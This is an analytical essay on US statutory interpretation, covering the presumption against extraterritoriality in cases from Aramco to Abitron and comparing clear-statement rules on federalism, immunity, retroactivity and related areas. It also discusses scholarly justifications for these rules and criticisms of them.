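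German law already governs what the managers of a factory in Germany may do. If American law applies there too, the managers may have to satisfy two sets of rules, and Germans lose some control over their own country. Even governments that ban the same conduct can disagree about remedies. Canada once told the Court that American triple damages for price-fixing would override Canada's decision to limit victims to their actual losses. If Congress has to be clear, legislators rather than a judge and a private plaintiff decide whether to risk this friction.

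The modern Court's second reason is that Congress usually has domestic problems in mind when it legislates. This reason concerns how to understand legislators rather than good policy, and it better explains why the Court applies the presumption even when no foreign law conflicts with the American one.

### An employee in Saudi Arabia

According to Dodge, the Court applied the presumption inconsistently after 1909 and not at all for nearly four decades after 1952. It revived the presumption in *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), or *Aramco*, in which an American citizen hired in Houston complained of discrimination at work in Saudi Arabia. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act exempted employers' treatment of foreigners outside the United States, which suggested that it protected Americans there. The Court thought this inference too weak and ruled for the employer. Justice Thurgood Marshall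 wrote in dissent that the presumption was not a clear-statement rule, and that judges still had to consider all the evidence of what Congress wanted.

Congress responded within the year with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which extended Title VII to Americans working abroad for American-controlled companies. The Act addressed courts' concern about conflicts with foreign law by excusing an employer if compliance would break the law of the country where the employee worked.

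### Fraud in Florida, shares in Australia

National Australia Bank bought HomeSide, a Florida mortgage company, in 1998. In 2001 it wrote down HomeSide's value by more than $2 billion, and the bank's share price fell. Australian investors who had bought the bank's shares outside the United States sued in New York. They alleged that HomeSide's executives had manipulated financial models in Florida and that the bank had known. They relied on section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which bans deception "in connection with the purchase or sale" of securities.

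For about forty years, lower courts decided such cases by asking whether enough of the fraud occurred in the United States or whether the fraud had substantial effects there. They were trying to determine what Congress would have wanted had it considered the question. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morrison v. National Australia Bank Ltd* (2010), Justice Antonin Scalia rejected this approach as unpredictable guesswork. He wrote, "When a statute gives no clear indication of an extraterritorial application, it has none."

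The Act's definition of interstate commerce gave the investors some support because it included communication with foreign countries. The Act also exempted people who traded securities outside American jurisdiction, and the federal government argued that this exemption would be pointless if the Act never applied abroad. Scalia thought this reading was possible at most, and held that a possible reading could not overcome the presumption. Another provision expressly covered some brokers' dealings on foreign exchanges, and Congress would not have needed it if the whole Act already applied there.

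The investors also argued that they were only asking the court to apply American law to a fraud in Florida. Scalia answered that most cases about foreign events have some connection with the United States, and that the presumption would be a "craven watchdog" if any domestic activity defeated it. He therefore asked what the "focus" of section 10(b) was. Because the section punishes deception only in connection with a purchase or sale, he concluded that Congress was concerned with transactions in the United States, not with where the deception began. The investors lost because they had bought their shares abroad.

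Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that the plaintiffs should lose but would have kept the lower courts' test, which Congress had left alone for decades. He accused the majority of turning a flexible rule of thumb into "something more like a clear statement rule". Scalia replied that it was not a clear statement rule if that meant a statute had to say "this law applies abroad", because courts could also consult context. This leaves much of Stevens's complaint unanswered, since a merely plausible inference from context is still not enough to apply a statute abroad.

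Congress partly reversed the result the following month. The Dodd-Frank Act let the federal government and its securities regulator sue over foreign transactions but did not let private investors do so, according to the University of Virginia law school's *Morrison v. Nat'l Australia Bank Ltd*.

### The two steps

In *RJR Nabisco, Inc. v. European Community* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court turned Scalia's reasoning into a general test, which courts apply to each provision separately.

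At step one, a court asks whether the provision gives a "clear, affirmative indication" that it applies abroad. If so, the provision covers foreign conduct within whatever limits Congress set, and the court does not need step two.

If there is no such indication, the court identifies the provision's focus, meaning the conduct Congress was trying to regulate or the people and interests it was trying to protect. The court then asks where the conduct relevant to that focus occurred. If it occurred in the United States, the claim can proceed even if other conduct took place abroad. If it occurred abroad, the claim fails even if other conduct took place in the United States.

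### Drug money and cigarettes

The European Community and 26 of its member states alleged that the tobacco company RJR Nabisco had helped launder drug money. They said traffickers sold drugs in Europe for euros, which then passed through brokers and wholesalers to pay for shipments of RJR's cigarettes. The plaintiffs sued under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which makes it a crime to use a pattern of certain other offences to run or take over an organisation.

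RICO does not expressly mention conduct abroad, but some of the offences it incorporates do. One of them, killing an American outside the United States, can happen only abroad. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for a Court that was unanimous on this point, held that an express statement was "not essential" because Congress could give a clear indication through a statute's structure. It would make little sense to list crimes committed abroad in a law that applied only within the United States.

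RJR suggested that Congress might have listed those crimes only for cases where the overall pattern was domestic. Alito thought the presumption did not require so narrow a reading, but he held that RICO applies abroad only as far as each incorporated offence does. A foreign killing can therefore count towards a pattern, but mail fraud counts only if it violates the mail-fraud statute inside the United States.

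The plaintiffs still lost, by four votes to three, because they were suing for damages. A separate section of RICO lets "any person injured in his business or property" by a violation recover triple damages. Alito held that this section needed its own clear indication that it applied abroad and had none, so plaintiffs had to prove an injury in the United States. He reasoned that private suits cause more international friction than prosecutions because no public official decides whether a case is worth the diplomatic trouble.

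Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out in dissent that the damages section incorporates the criminal provisions much as those provisions incorporate other offences. Congress had also borrowed the section's wording from an antitrust law that the Court had already applied to foreign injuries. Alito replied that the antitrust law expressly included foreign companies among those who could sue, while RICO did not.

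Ginsburg had the better argument about the text. The danger of offending foreign governments was also hard to see, since foreign governments had brought the suit. Alito answered that the same words would govern suits by private plaintiffs, who might care less about diplomacy. That is a fair point about giving a statute one meaning, but it rests on the risks of foreign lawsuits and is little evidence of what Congress had indicated. *RJR Nabisco and the Runaway Canon*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*'s online edition, argues that the decision finished turning the presumption from a way of following Congress's wishes into a way of restraining Congress.

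### Lost contracts and hidden assets

Two later cases show how step two works when events occur in several countries. In *WesternGeco LLC v. ION Geophysical Corp.* (2018), ION, an American company, shipped parts to customers abroad, who assembled them into a system that competed with WesternGeco's patented technology for surveying the ocean floor. The Court let WesternGeco recover profits it had lost on foreign contracts, because the infringing act, supplying the parts, took place in the United States.

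The Court returned to the damages section of RICO in *Yegiazaryan v. Smagin* (2023). A Russian resident had won an arbitration award against a man living in California and turned it into a California judgment. He alleged that the debtor then hid assets. The debtor argued that a Russian resident suffers such a loss in Russia. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for six justices, looked at all the circumstances and found a domestic injury, because much of the alleged scheme took place in California and frustrated rights that the California judgment had created. Alito complained in dissent that this approach gave lower courts almost no guidance.

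### Remote controls in Europe

In *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023), decided a week after *Smagin*, the Supreme Court justices disagreed about the test itself. Hetronic, an American company, makes black-and-yellow radio remote controls for construction equipment. Abitron, a group of European companies and one individual, had distributed them under licence but came to believe that it owned the rights and began selling its own versions under Hetronic's brand, mostly in Europe.

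Hetronic sued Abitron under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, and a jury awarded Hetronic about $96 million for sales worldwide. An appeals court upheld the award because Abitron's conduct had affected the United States enough to give the country a strong interest in the case. In 2022 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide a question in which Abitron's lawyers stated that 97 percent of roughly $90 million in sales were of products that never reached the United States.

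All nine justices set the ruling aside and agreed that the Act failed step one. The Act bans the unauthorised "use in commerce" of a trademark when that use is likely to cause confusion, and defines commerce as "all commerce which may lawfully be regulated by Congress". That definition literally includes foreign commerce, since Congress can regulate it, but the Court had already held that even an express reference to foreign commerce was not enough.

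At step two the Court split five to four. Alito, writing for the majority, saw no need to choose between preventing confusion and protecting trademark owners as the focus. On either view, the relevant conduct was using the mark in commerce, and that use had to occur in the United States. Sotomayor thought the focus was consumer confusion and would have applied the Act wherever confusion was likely in the United States, even if the seller had acted entirely abroad.

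Suppose a boat leaks fuel on the Canadian side of Lake Superior, and the fuel drifts to a marina in Minnesota. If the focus of the Clean Lakes Act is the cost of cleaning up American waters, the marina can sue under Sotomayor's approach but not under Alito's, because the leak occurred in Canada.

Alito thought that a test based on likely effects would reduce the presumption against extraterritoriality, which Scalia had called a watchdog, to a "muzzled Chihuahua". Trademark law is territorial, so each country decides who owns a mark within its borders, but a sale in one country can confuse people in many others. Alito warned that the system would collapse if enough countries applied their own laws to that confusion. The European Commission had told the Court that it would be "unseemly" meddling for the United States to police infringement in Germany.

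If Abitron's figures were right, most of the award would probably have failed under either test. The justices disagreed mainly about goods that Abitron sold abroad and someone else brought into the United States. The majority's rule does not fully settle even those cases. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who supplied the fifth vote, imagined a German company selling handbags marked "Coache" to American students on holiday. She thought the company would be using its mark in American commerce if the students resold the bags at home, even though it had done nothing further, but not if they merely carried them there. Her reading would restore much of what Sotomayor wanted, and Alito declined to say whether it was correct.

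### Does the test exclude cases Congress meant to cover?

Dodge, who filed a brief supporting the test that Sotomayor adopted, argues that a concern with domestic problems differs from a concern with domestic conduct. Congress often legislates to prevent harm in the United States, and conduct abroad can cause that harm. He also argues that *Abitron* abandoned the approach in *Morrison*, where the alleged fraud took place in Florida but the Court decided the case based on where the shares were purchased.

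| Case | What decided step two | Where it occurred | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Morrison* | Purchase of shares | Outside the United States | Claim failed |
| *RJR Nabisco*, damages claim | Injury to business or property | Europe | Claim failed |
| *WesternGeco* | Supplying parts that infringed a patent | United States | Foreign profits recoverable |
| *Smagin* | Injury to business or property | California | Claim could proceed |
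| *Abitron* | Use of the trademark in commerce | Mostly Europe | Sent back to the appeals court |

The table supports Dodge's account of the earlier cases, since in *RJR Nabisco* and *Smagin* the Court located an injury without requiring domestic conduct by the defendant. In Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026), Dodge suggests that Alito put the phrase "conduct relevant to the statute's focus" into *RJR Nabisco* so that he could rely on it later. All seven justices who took part accepted that passage.

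Dodge fears that courts will now limit securities and antitrust law too. The danger to antitrust law seems smaller than he suggests. In 1993 the Court held that the main antitrust statute covers foreign conduct with substantial effects in the United States, and Alito's opinion in *Abitron* cites that ruling for an example of an extraterritorial provision. Such a provision passes step one, so the requirement of domestic conduct never applies. For securities, a court could treat the purchase as the relevant conduct, as Alito did when he described *Morrison*. Dodge's criticism is strongest for statutes like the Lanham Act, which fail step one but protect Americans from harm that may begin abroad.

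The best defence of the majority is that it gives people a rule they can apply before they act. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Two New Supreme Court Decisions on the Presumption Against Extraterritoriality* argues that the presumption should replace open-ended balancing with definite rules and make Congress decide how far its laws extend. A foreign seller usually knows where it delivers its goods but may not know where they will end up. The trademark owner could still sue whoever resold them in the United States. But the article concedes that *Abitron* and *Smagin* give lower courts little guidance.

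This defence is persuasive for trademarks, because Hetronic could also register its marks in Europe and enforce them there. It is weaker for a statute that protects Americans from a harm that foreign governments have little reason to prevent. The majority's claim about friction is also open to question, because the executive branch, which conducts foreign relations, had told the Court that applying the Lanham Act to foreign conduct likely to confuse Americans was consistent with US treaties.

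### The test in 2026

Dodge wrote in June 2026 that federal courts had used the two steps "in case after case" for ten years, but not every ruling about abuses abroad depends on them. In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum Co.* (2013), the Court used the presumption to reject claims under the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue over some violations of international law. *Cisco v. Doe* (2026) also concerned that statute, but the decision rests on limits on judges' power to create claims, not on the presumption.

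In *RJR Nabisco*, Alito wrote that courts must apply step one even to a statute that "merely confers jurisdiction", a phrase that could still cause trouble. The law that lets federal courts try federal crimes does not mention events abroad, and state courts cannot hear those prosecutions. If the presumption applied to that law, no American court could try someone for killing an American overseas, although Congress has expressly made such killings a crime. Dodge knew of no court that had read the phrase that broadly.

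## How much clarity each rule demands

Judges use many different phrases to describe the clarity they require of Congress, and it is hard to tell from the phrases alone which rules are strict. The table compares seven rules by what triggers them, what courts require and what evidence courts accept.

| Rule | Effect that triggers it | What courts ask for | Can structure or legislative history supply it? | Can it defeat the best reading? |
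|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federalism | Changing the usual balance between federal and state power | "Unmistakably clear" (*Gregory*); "exceedingly clear language" (*Sackett*) | Structure perhaps; history probably not, since coverage must be "plain to anyone reading the Act" | Yes; in *Gregory* the majority never said which reading was better |
| Immunity | Exposing a government to a suit | "Unmistakably clear in the language of the statute" | Structure: no in *Dellmuth*, yes in *CIMEX*. History: no | Yes, as in *Atascadero* |
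| Funding conditions | Binding a recipient of federal money to a duty or remedy | "Unambiguously" (*Pennhurst*) | Structure: yes. History: consulted in *Pennhurst*, not enough in *Murphy* | Yes, though in *Pennhurst* the Court thought the state also had the better reading |
| Treaty rights | Ending a right that a treaty secured | "Clear evidence that Congress actually considered the conflict" (*Dion*) | Both | Yes, as in *Menominee* |
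| Avoidance (modern form) | Raising a serious constitutional doubt | Words that leave no safer reading "fairly possible" | Both, in *DeBartolo* | Yes, if the text allows another reading |
| Retroactivity | Attaching new consequences to past conduct | Language "so clear that it could sustain only one interpretation" (*Lindh*) | Disputed: in *Landgraf* Stevens consulted history and Scalia objected | Yes, though in *Landgraf* the text gave little guidance either way |
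| Territorial reach | Applying a statute to conduct abroad | "Clear, affirmative indication" (*RJR Nabisco*) | Structure: yes in *RJR Nabisco*. History: uncertain, though *Morrison* allowed "context" | Yes, and it probably did in *Aramco* |

All seven rules can make a court reject the best reading of a statute, which courts normally adopt. In the lecture *Best Meaning Interpretation*, Rao, a federal appeals judge, quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *Loper Bright* that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible." Nagle explains that a judge usually asks what a statute means, but under a clear-statement rule asks whether it means one particular thing.

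The rules differ most in the evidence they allow. A committee report can help prove that Congress ended a treaty right, but not that it removed a state's immunity. Walker (2026) argues in *Vagueness' Three Faces* that literalism survives in doctrines that depend on a lack of clarity, even though judges now say they always read words in context. That describes *Dellmuth* fairly, but it is much less true of *Dion*, where the Court looked at how Congress came to write the permit provision.

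### Three grades of rule

Eskridge and Frickey (1992), in *Quasi-Constitutional Law*, sorted substantive canons into three grades by what it takes to overcome them. Any persuasive argument from a statute's text, purpose or legislative history can overcome a presumption. Tie-breakers belong with the presumptions, because they yield when one reading is even slightly better supported than another. Overcoming an ordinary clear-statement rule requires evidence from the statute itself, either express or implied. Only unmistakable statutory text that addresses the specific problem can satisfy a super-strong clear-statement rule.

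In the marina's suit over the leaking patrol boat, a committee report saying that the Clean Lakes Act covers federal boats would help overcome a presumption, but it would not help satisfy either stricter kind of rule. The Act's exemption for Navy ships implies that the Act covers other federal boats, and that implication might satisfy an ordinary clear-statement rule. A super-strong rule would require words like "including the United States".

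Eskridge and Frickey compared the Supreme Court's decisions from the late 1970s with those from 1981 to 1991. In 1973 the Court had looked for evidence in legislative history before deciding that Congress had left the states' immunity intact. By 1991 it had adopted super-strong rules for state immunity and, in *Gregory*, for federal control of core state functions. *Nordic Village* added one for federal immunity in 1992. Eskridge and Frickey put the rules from *Pennhurst* and *Aramco* in the middle grade.

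They also found a super-strong rule protecting the President's power over foreign affairs, but the evidence for it is weaker. A statute required the executive branch to report countries whose fishing would "diminish the effectiveness" of international conservation programmes. Japan regularly exceeded the whaling limits, yet in *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986) the Court held that the executive did not have to report Japan. They acknowledge elsewhere in the article that the Court's habit of deferring to agencies helps explain the result, so the case may not show a separate rule.

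### Structure and individual rights

Eskridge and Frickey noticed that the strongest rules protected constitutional structure, especially the states' position, more than individual rights. These were also areas where the Court almost never struck down federal laws. Congress could constitutionally do nearly anything to the states, but only if it used extraordinarily specific language.

They contrasted two decisions from 1991. In *Aramco*, the Court strengthened a canon that protected American companies operating abroad, while in *Rust v. Sullivan* it declined to use a canon that would have protected individuals. Doctors in a federally funded programme had been free to discuss abortion with pregnant patients for about 20 years before the government banned such advice under an open-ended statute. The majority upheld the ban. Three dissenters thought it violated the doctors' freedom of speech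 and the patients' right to an abortion. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who wrote *Gregory*, dissented separately and would have used constitutional avoidance. She wrote that Congress could force the constitutional question "by legislating more explicitly."

In *Blatchford v. Native Village of Noatak* (1991), two canons conflicted. The village relied on a federal jurisdiction statute to sue Alaska. Courts usually give a generous reading to statutes that benefit tribes, but they require unmistakable language before allowing a suit against a state. The Court applied the state immunity canon and ruled for Alaska. According to Eskridge and Frickey, the majority did not mention the canon that favoured the village, as the dissent pointed out.

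Later cases support the ranking only in part. The Court kept reading federal waivers of immunity narrowly, as in *FAA v. Cooper*. But in *INS v. St. Cyr* (2001), it protected individual liberty with a rule as strict as any that protects governments. St. Cyr, an immigrant who had pleaded guilty to selling drugs, filed a habeas petition arguing that he could still seek relief from deportation. The government argued that Congress had taken away federal courts' power to hear the petition in 1996. The Court required "a clear and unambiguous statement" that Congress meant to repeal habeas jurisdiction, and found none, even though one section was titled "Elimination of Custody Review by Habeas Corpus". Justice Antonin Scalia complained in dissent that the majority had invented a "superclear statement" requirement.

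The prisoner is the one who benefits from habeas corpus, although the writ is arguably also partly structural, since it lets courts check the executive, and the Constitution itself limits Congress's power to suspend it. The presumption against retroactivity is also hard to fit into the 1992 pattern. The wording in *Lindh* is at least as strict as the immunity formula, and the presumption has protected immigrants as well as companies.

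The immunity rules have meanwhile become easier to satisfy. In *Coughlin*, a general phrase about governments was enough to remove a tribe's immunity. The Court's requirement of "exceedingly clear language" in *Sackett* also complicates the pattern, because it protects private landowners as well as states.

The 1992 ranking thus describes the 1980s well but is an unreliable guide to the present. That does not refute Eskridge and Frickey's broader argument that canons express the values of the justices who use them. They predicted that different Courts would emphasise different canons, or even create new ones.

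### Must a court find ambiguity first?

Judges also disagree about when a canon applies. Suppose two judges each think there is a 70 per cent chance that the Clean Lakes Act covers federal boats, and both accept a canon that protects the government only if the text is ambiguous. One judge calls a text clear once she is 65 per cent sure of its meaning, so she never reaches the canon, and the marina wins. The other calls a text clear only at 90 per cent, so he finds the Act ambiguous, applies the canon and rules for the government. The marina's $40,000 therefore depends on how sure each judge must be before calling a text clear, even though they agree about the words and the canon.

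In *The Role of the Judiciary in Maintaining the Separation of Powers*, a lecture he gave before joining the Supreme Court, Kavanaugh (2018) said that no definitive guide exists for telling clear language from ambiguous language, and that too much depends on judges' instincts. He called this problem "very troubling" and suggested that courts might avoid attaching serious consequences to whether they call language clear or ambiguous.

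A judge can apply the canon from the outset, presuming that the government is immune and asking whether the Act overcomes that presumption. The judge does not need to find the Act ambiguous first, but must still decide whether it is clear enough, so much of the uncertainty remains.

Applying a canon from the outset also extends it to statutes whose words are broad but not ambiguous. In *Atascadero*, California was plainly a "recipient of Federal assistance", so the Court would have had trouble applying the immunity rule if that rule had required ambiguity. The canon favouring tribes does require ambiguity, so it did not apply in *Carcieri*.

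Courts apply some well-established rules at different stages. They start with the presumption against extraterritoriality and look for something to overcome it, but they turn to the presumption against retroactivity later. In *Fernandez-Vargas v. Gonzales* (2006), a man who had returned to the United States after being deported wanted the Supreme Court to use the presumption against retroactivity to help interpret a new immigration law. The Court refused because the presumption applies only after a court finds that a statute has no clear provision on the period it covers and that applying the statute would have a retroactive effect.

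### Different thresholds for different canons

Gluck reported in February 2026 that several justices had stopped requiring ambiguity for the canons they favour. For decades, she wrote, courts had to find ambiguity before using a canon or legislative history. Many lawyers thought Congress had in effect left the unclear points for courts to settle. That reasoning does not justify applying a canon from the start, which can influence the result even when the text is clear.

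In the tariffs case, three justices who voted against the President's tariffs took different positions on ambiguity and the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts called the statute ambiguous several times and applied the doctrine. Justice Neil Gorsuch found no ambiguity but applied the doctrine anyway. Justice Elena Kagan did not apply it because she found no ambiguity.

According to Gluck, Justice Brett Kavanaugh sets different thresholds for different canons. He would apply the severability canon, under which courts keep the rest of a law when one part is unconstitutional, as a presumption from the start of his analysis. He would use the canons favouring tribes and military veterans only if a statute was still ambiguous at the end. For lenity, which favours criminal defendants, he has required "grievous ambiguity", a test Gorsuch has objected is too strict.

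| Canon | When Kavanaugh would use it |
|---|---|
| Severability | From the beginning |
| Tribes and veterans | As a tie-breaker, if the text remains ambiguous |
| Lenity | Only if the ambiguity is "grievous" |

Some of these differences may be justified. Severability concerns what to do after a court finds a constitutional violation, which statutes often do not specify. Kavanaugh has also asked what constitutional value would justify a stronger canon for tribes. But constitutional value cannot explain his treatment of lenity, because lenity rests partly on the due process principle that people should have fair notice of what is a crime. The "grievous ambiguity" standard is also in tension with his 2018 lecture. It makes lenity rarer, but a judge still has to decide by instinct whether an ambiguity is grievous.

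Litigants cannot look up the right threshold either. Gluck argues in *Overruling Chevron Without a Coherent Theory of Statutory Interpretation* (2025) that the Court has no predictable hierarchy for its rules of interpretation, although ambiguity triggers most of them. A lawyer may know that a canon exists but not whether the Court will use it first, last or not at all.

### Strict words and mild words

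A strictly worded rule can be fairly easy to satisfy. In *CIMEX*, for example, the Supreme Court found it "unmistakably clear" from the Helms-Burton Act's "entire architecture" that the Act removed immunity, although the Act never mentions immunity from suit.

In *Aramco*, the case about the American employee in Saudi Arabia, the Court by contrast made a canon much harder to overcome than its wording suggests. It quoted the old rule that a statute applies only at home "unless a contrary intent appears", but then required Congress to have expressed that intent clearly. Title VII's broad wording, its exemption for foreigners working abroad, and the enforcing agency's long-standing support for the employee's position were not enough. Eskridge and Frickey thought it very probable that Congress had expected the law to cover such employees. They added that there is usually little risk of offending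 another country when American law governs how an American company treats an American.

Justice Thurgood Marshall recognised in his *Aramco* dissent that the majority was applying a clear-statement rule. Such rules, he wrote, "shield important values from an insufficiently strong legislative intent", whereas a presumption is meant to help a court determine what Congress intended. Some lower courts nonetheless took the majority's mild wording literally. Nagle cites decisions from 1993 and 1994 in which two federal appeals courts denied that *Aramco* had created a clear-statement rule.

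In 2016, however, the Court in *RJR Nabisco* held that a statute satisfied the territorial rule, relying on an inference much like the one it had rejected in *Aramco*. It required a "clear, affirmative indication" but found one in the racketeering law's list of foreign crimes, which would have made little sense in a purely domestic law. Title VII's exemption for foreigners working abroad, the provision at issue in *Aramco*, would have made just as little sense if Title VII applied only within the United States. The safest course for someone drafting a statute is to name the disputed effect in the text, whatever formula the Court uses.

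## What could justify demanding explicit text

A court that denies a statute an effect Congress probably intended needs a reason for doing so. Defenders of clear-statement rules have offered four: legislators seldom want the effect the rule disfavours; Congress should face important choices openly; judges should protect constitutional values they cannot easily enforce in other ways; and the side better able to get a new law from Congress should have to ask for one.

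### The cost of each mistake

A court reading an unclear statute can err by giving it an effect Congress did not intend or by withholding one Congress did intend. A simple calculation shows when the court should risk the second error. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can measure the harm from either error.

Let *p* be the chance that Congress intended the effect. Let L1 be the loss if the court wrongly gives the statute that effect, and L2 the loss if it wrongly withholds it. Giving the statute that effect has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × L1, and withholding it has an expected loss of *p* × L2. Withholding has the lower expected loss when *p* is below L1/(L1 + L2).

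If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 0.5 and the court follows the likelier reading. If *p* is 0.8, L1 is 9 and L2 is 1, the threshold is 0.9, so the court withholds the effect even though Congress probably wanted it. The expected loss would be 1.8 from giving effect and 0.8 from withholding it.

Elhauge (2002) similarly argues in *Preference-Estimating Statutory Default Rules* that where a statute's meaning doesn't settle a question, courts should minimise the expected dissatisfaction of the preferences that Congress could enact. This can favour a moderate reading even when a more extreme one is more likely to be what Congress wanted.

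Anyone who defends a high threshold for clear text has to explain why one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a marina sues the federal government for $40,000 over a leaking patrol boat. The Treasury's loss if it wrongly pays looks the same as the marina's loss if it wrongly goes unpaid. A defender of immunity therefore has to show that something else, such as Congress's control over public money, makes wrongly paying several times worse than wrongly refusing to pay.

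### Do legislators seldom want the effect?

*The Price of Public Action* (Stephenson 2008) describes the usual predictive argument for these canons. Legislators are reluctant to intrude on sensitive subjects, so if a statute merely suggests that they did, they probably did not mean to. For example, Congress usually legislates about domestic problems, so a judge can reasonably doubt that a general phrase covers a factory in Germany. The inference is stronger when nobody debated the provision.

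But this argument concerns *p*, not the threshold. A judge who thinks Congress seldom strips states of immunity should lower *p*. If *p* is still 0.8 after that, the judge has already counted Congress's reluctance and cannot use it again to require 0.9.

Courts nevertheless keep defending these canons, especially constitutional avoidance, as predictions of what legislators intend. In *Clear Statement Rules and the Constitution* (2010), the Harvard law professor John Manning wrote that "virtually no one (except the Supreme Court Justices)" still found this a plausible account of what a rational legislator would intend. A student note in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Chevron and the Substantive Canons*, quotes the remark and also reports that most commentators reject the prediction.

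### Making Congress face the choice

Thurgood Marshall explained in *Bass* that a clear statement shows Congress has faced the issue. This rationale does not depend on predicting what Congress wants. Stephenson describes two kinds of concealment that explicit text might prevent. A few well-informed legislators or lobbyists might hide a statute's effect from the rest of the majority, or the whole legislature might hide it from the voters.

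Demanding explicit text can also stop Congress from leaving a hard choice to an agency. The Supreme Court says that Congress may not delegate its legislative power, but it has struck down statutes on that ground only twice, both times in 1935, because judges have no good way to decide how much discretion is too much. The law professor Cass Sunstein calls many clear-statement rules "nondelegation canons" because they keep certain decisions with Congress. *Lessons from a Nondelegation Canon* (Manning 2008) explains that these rules let a judge ask only whether an agency is deciding a subject reserved for Congress, instead of whether its discretion is too broad. Congress can still override state law or impose retroactive liability if it makes the decision itself.

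Explicit words are poor evidence that Congress deliberated. The Senate passed the explicit amendment at issue in *Ratha* on the day three senators proposed it. If the purpose is to ensure that Congress considered the issue, the *Dion* test for treaty rights serves it better than the text-only rule in *Dellmuth*.

A text-only rule is easier to defend as a way of making legislators answer to voters. A senator who votes for the words "a state shall not be immune" cannot easily deny having voted to let people sue the states. This benefit depends on voters or journalists noticing the words.

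The argument is also weaker when legislators deliberately leave a point unclear because they can't agree on it, as Stevens thought they did in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. A clear-statement rule then gives one faction a result it could not win by a vote. Any other way of settling the point will also favour somebody, but a court that follows the best reading at least uses the words the factions did agree on.

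### Values that courts cannot easily enforce

Some constitutional principles are hard to turn into a workable test. The Court tried to shield the states' "traditional governmental functions" from federal regulation, but gave up in *Garcia* because it could not settle which functions qualified. Scholars call such principles underenforced. Defenders of clear-statement rules say judges can protect these principles through how they interpret statutes, without striking any down.

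Young (2000), in *Constitutional Avoidance, Resistance Norms, and the Preservation of Judicial Review*, calls a rule of this kind a resistance norm. Whereas an ordinary constitutional limit leaves a law either valid or void, a resistance norm makes a disfavoured law harder to enact without forbidding it. The amount of resistance may depend on how strong the government's interest is or how plainly Congress has spoken. Young sees no reason why a constitutional value should matter only when it would make a statute void. He therefore accepts avoidance's effect on laws that the Constitution allows, which Richard Posner attacked, and argues that a judge who reads such a law narrowly is enforcing the Constitution.

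In *The Constitution Outside the Constitution*, Young (2007) gives a further reason for considering these values. In practice, federal statutes set most of the boundary between state and federal power and create many of people's most important rights. If so, a judge would seldom protect federalism by considering it only when deciding whether to strike down a law.

Critics reply that drawing lines is still difficult when a court interprets a statute instead of the Constitution. *Chevron and the Substantive Canons* reports that they ask why, if courts have good reasons not to enforce a value fully in constitutional cases, the same reasons don't apply to interpretation. The justices could not define a traditional state function in 1985, and they had no better definition of the "usual constitutional balance" in 1991. A misplaced line does less harm under a clear-statement rule, because Congress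 can override it by statute. But rulings that interpret statutes attract less notice than rulings that strike them down, so judges may make them more readily and defend them less carefully.

### Raising the price of a law

Stephenson explains how a resistance norm could help even if judges are bad at weighing constitutional values against public needs. He imagines a bill regulating internet providers that might protect national security or copyright but might also let the government monitor private communications. Judges can roughly assess the harm to privacy, but Congress knows much more about the benefits, and the government's lawyers have a strong incentive to exaggerate them. A court can make the monitoring power harder to enact and see whether Congress still wants it, instead of trying to check the lawyers' claims.

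Suppose the harm to privacy is 50, but legislators weigh it at only 20. (These numbers are invented too, and leave aside the ordinary effort of passing a bill.) Congress will pass any monitoring power it values at more than 20, including one worth 30 that does more harm than good. If the need for explicit text adds a burden of 30 for legislators, Congress will pass only powers it values at more than 50. The court then blocks the harmful law without estimating its benefits.

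Manning's name for this extra cost is the "clarity tax". A few more words may look cheap, but Stephenson gives several reasons why they may not be:

- Staff have to work out what wording the courts will accept, which takes time from other bills.
- A member of the coalition can demand something in return for agreeing to the new clause, and an opponent can use it to delay the bill.
- Plain words may draw public attention to a power that its supporters would rather keep quiet.

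The law professor James Brudney, whom Stephenson quotes, adds that a small but determined minority can obstruct even details that most legislators support.

The method works only if Congress undervalues the constitutional interest but does not want to harm it. California prison officials once separated new prisoners by race for 60 days, apparently to prevent violence. Stephenson thinks the officials may have given equality too little weight, but would have liked the policy less if they had known it did more damage. Southern legislatures, by contrast, passed segregation laws in order to subordinate Black Americans, so their willingness to make a great effort to pass such laws would have been a sign of greater harm, not greater benefit.

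Stephenson's argument also requires that Congress know more than the court about what a law will do, and that the court have a fair idea of how Congress's preferences are skewed. The demand for explicit text must burden legislators enough to change what they do, but the burden must be greater for them than for the public, which loses when they neglect other useful work. Stephenson claims only that these conditions hold often enough to matter.

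The most doubtful condition is that Congress is more willing to do the work of passing explicit text when a law would benefit the public more. A well-funded industry may easily afford to lobby for an explicit clause, while prisoners who want damages from a state may be unable to get one even if their case is strong. Whether a law includes the clause then depends at least as much on its supporters' political strength as on the law's value.

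### Specific bargains or general values?

Manning's main objection is that judges have no general constitutional values to protect in this way. His 2010 article argues that the Constitution contains specific bargains, and that judges may not extract a value from them and promote it separately. *Federalism and the Generality Problem in Constitutional Interpretation* (Manning 2009) had already made this argument about federalism. Several clauses assume that states will continue to exist, and others limit federal power. The Court inferred from them a general purpose of preserving state sovereignty, then used that purpose to create limits that no clause contains, including the federalism clear-statement rule.

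The Constitution gives every state two senators and Congress a list of powers. Supporters of strong states and supporters of a strong national government could both accept those terms. Manning argues that a judge who derives "federalism" from them and adds a new obstacle to federal laws gives one side more than those terms did. A judge could just as easily derive a value of national strength from the clause that makes federal law supreme. *The U.S. Supreme Court and “Freestanding Federalism”*, a short summary of Manning's argument, notes that the Court now refuses to treat ordinary statutes this way. It quotes the objection that moving from a law's specific means to its general aims "dishonors the level of generality at which lawmakers choose to legislate."

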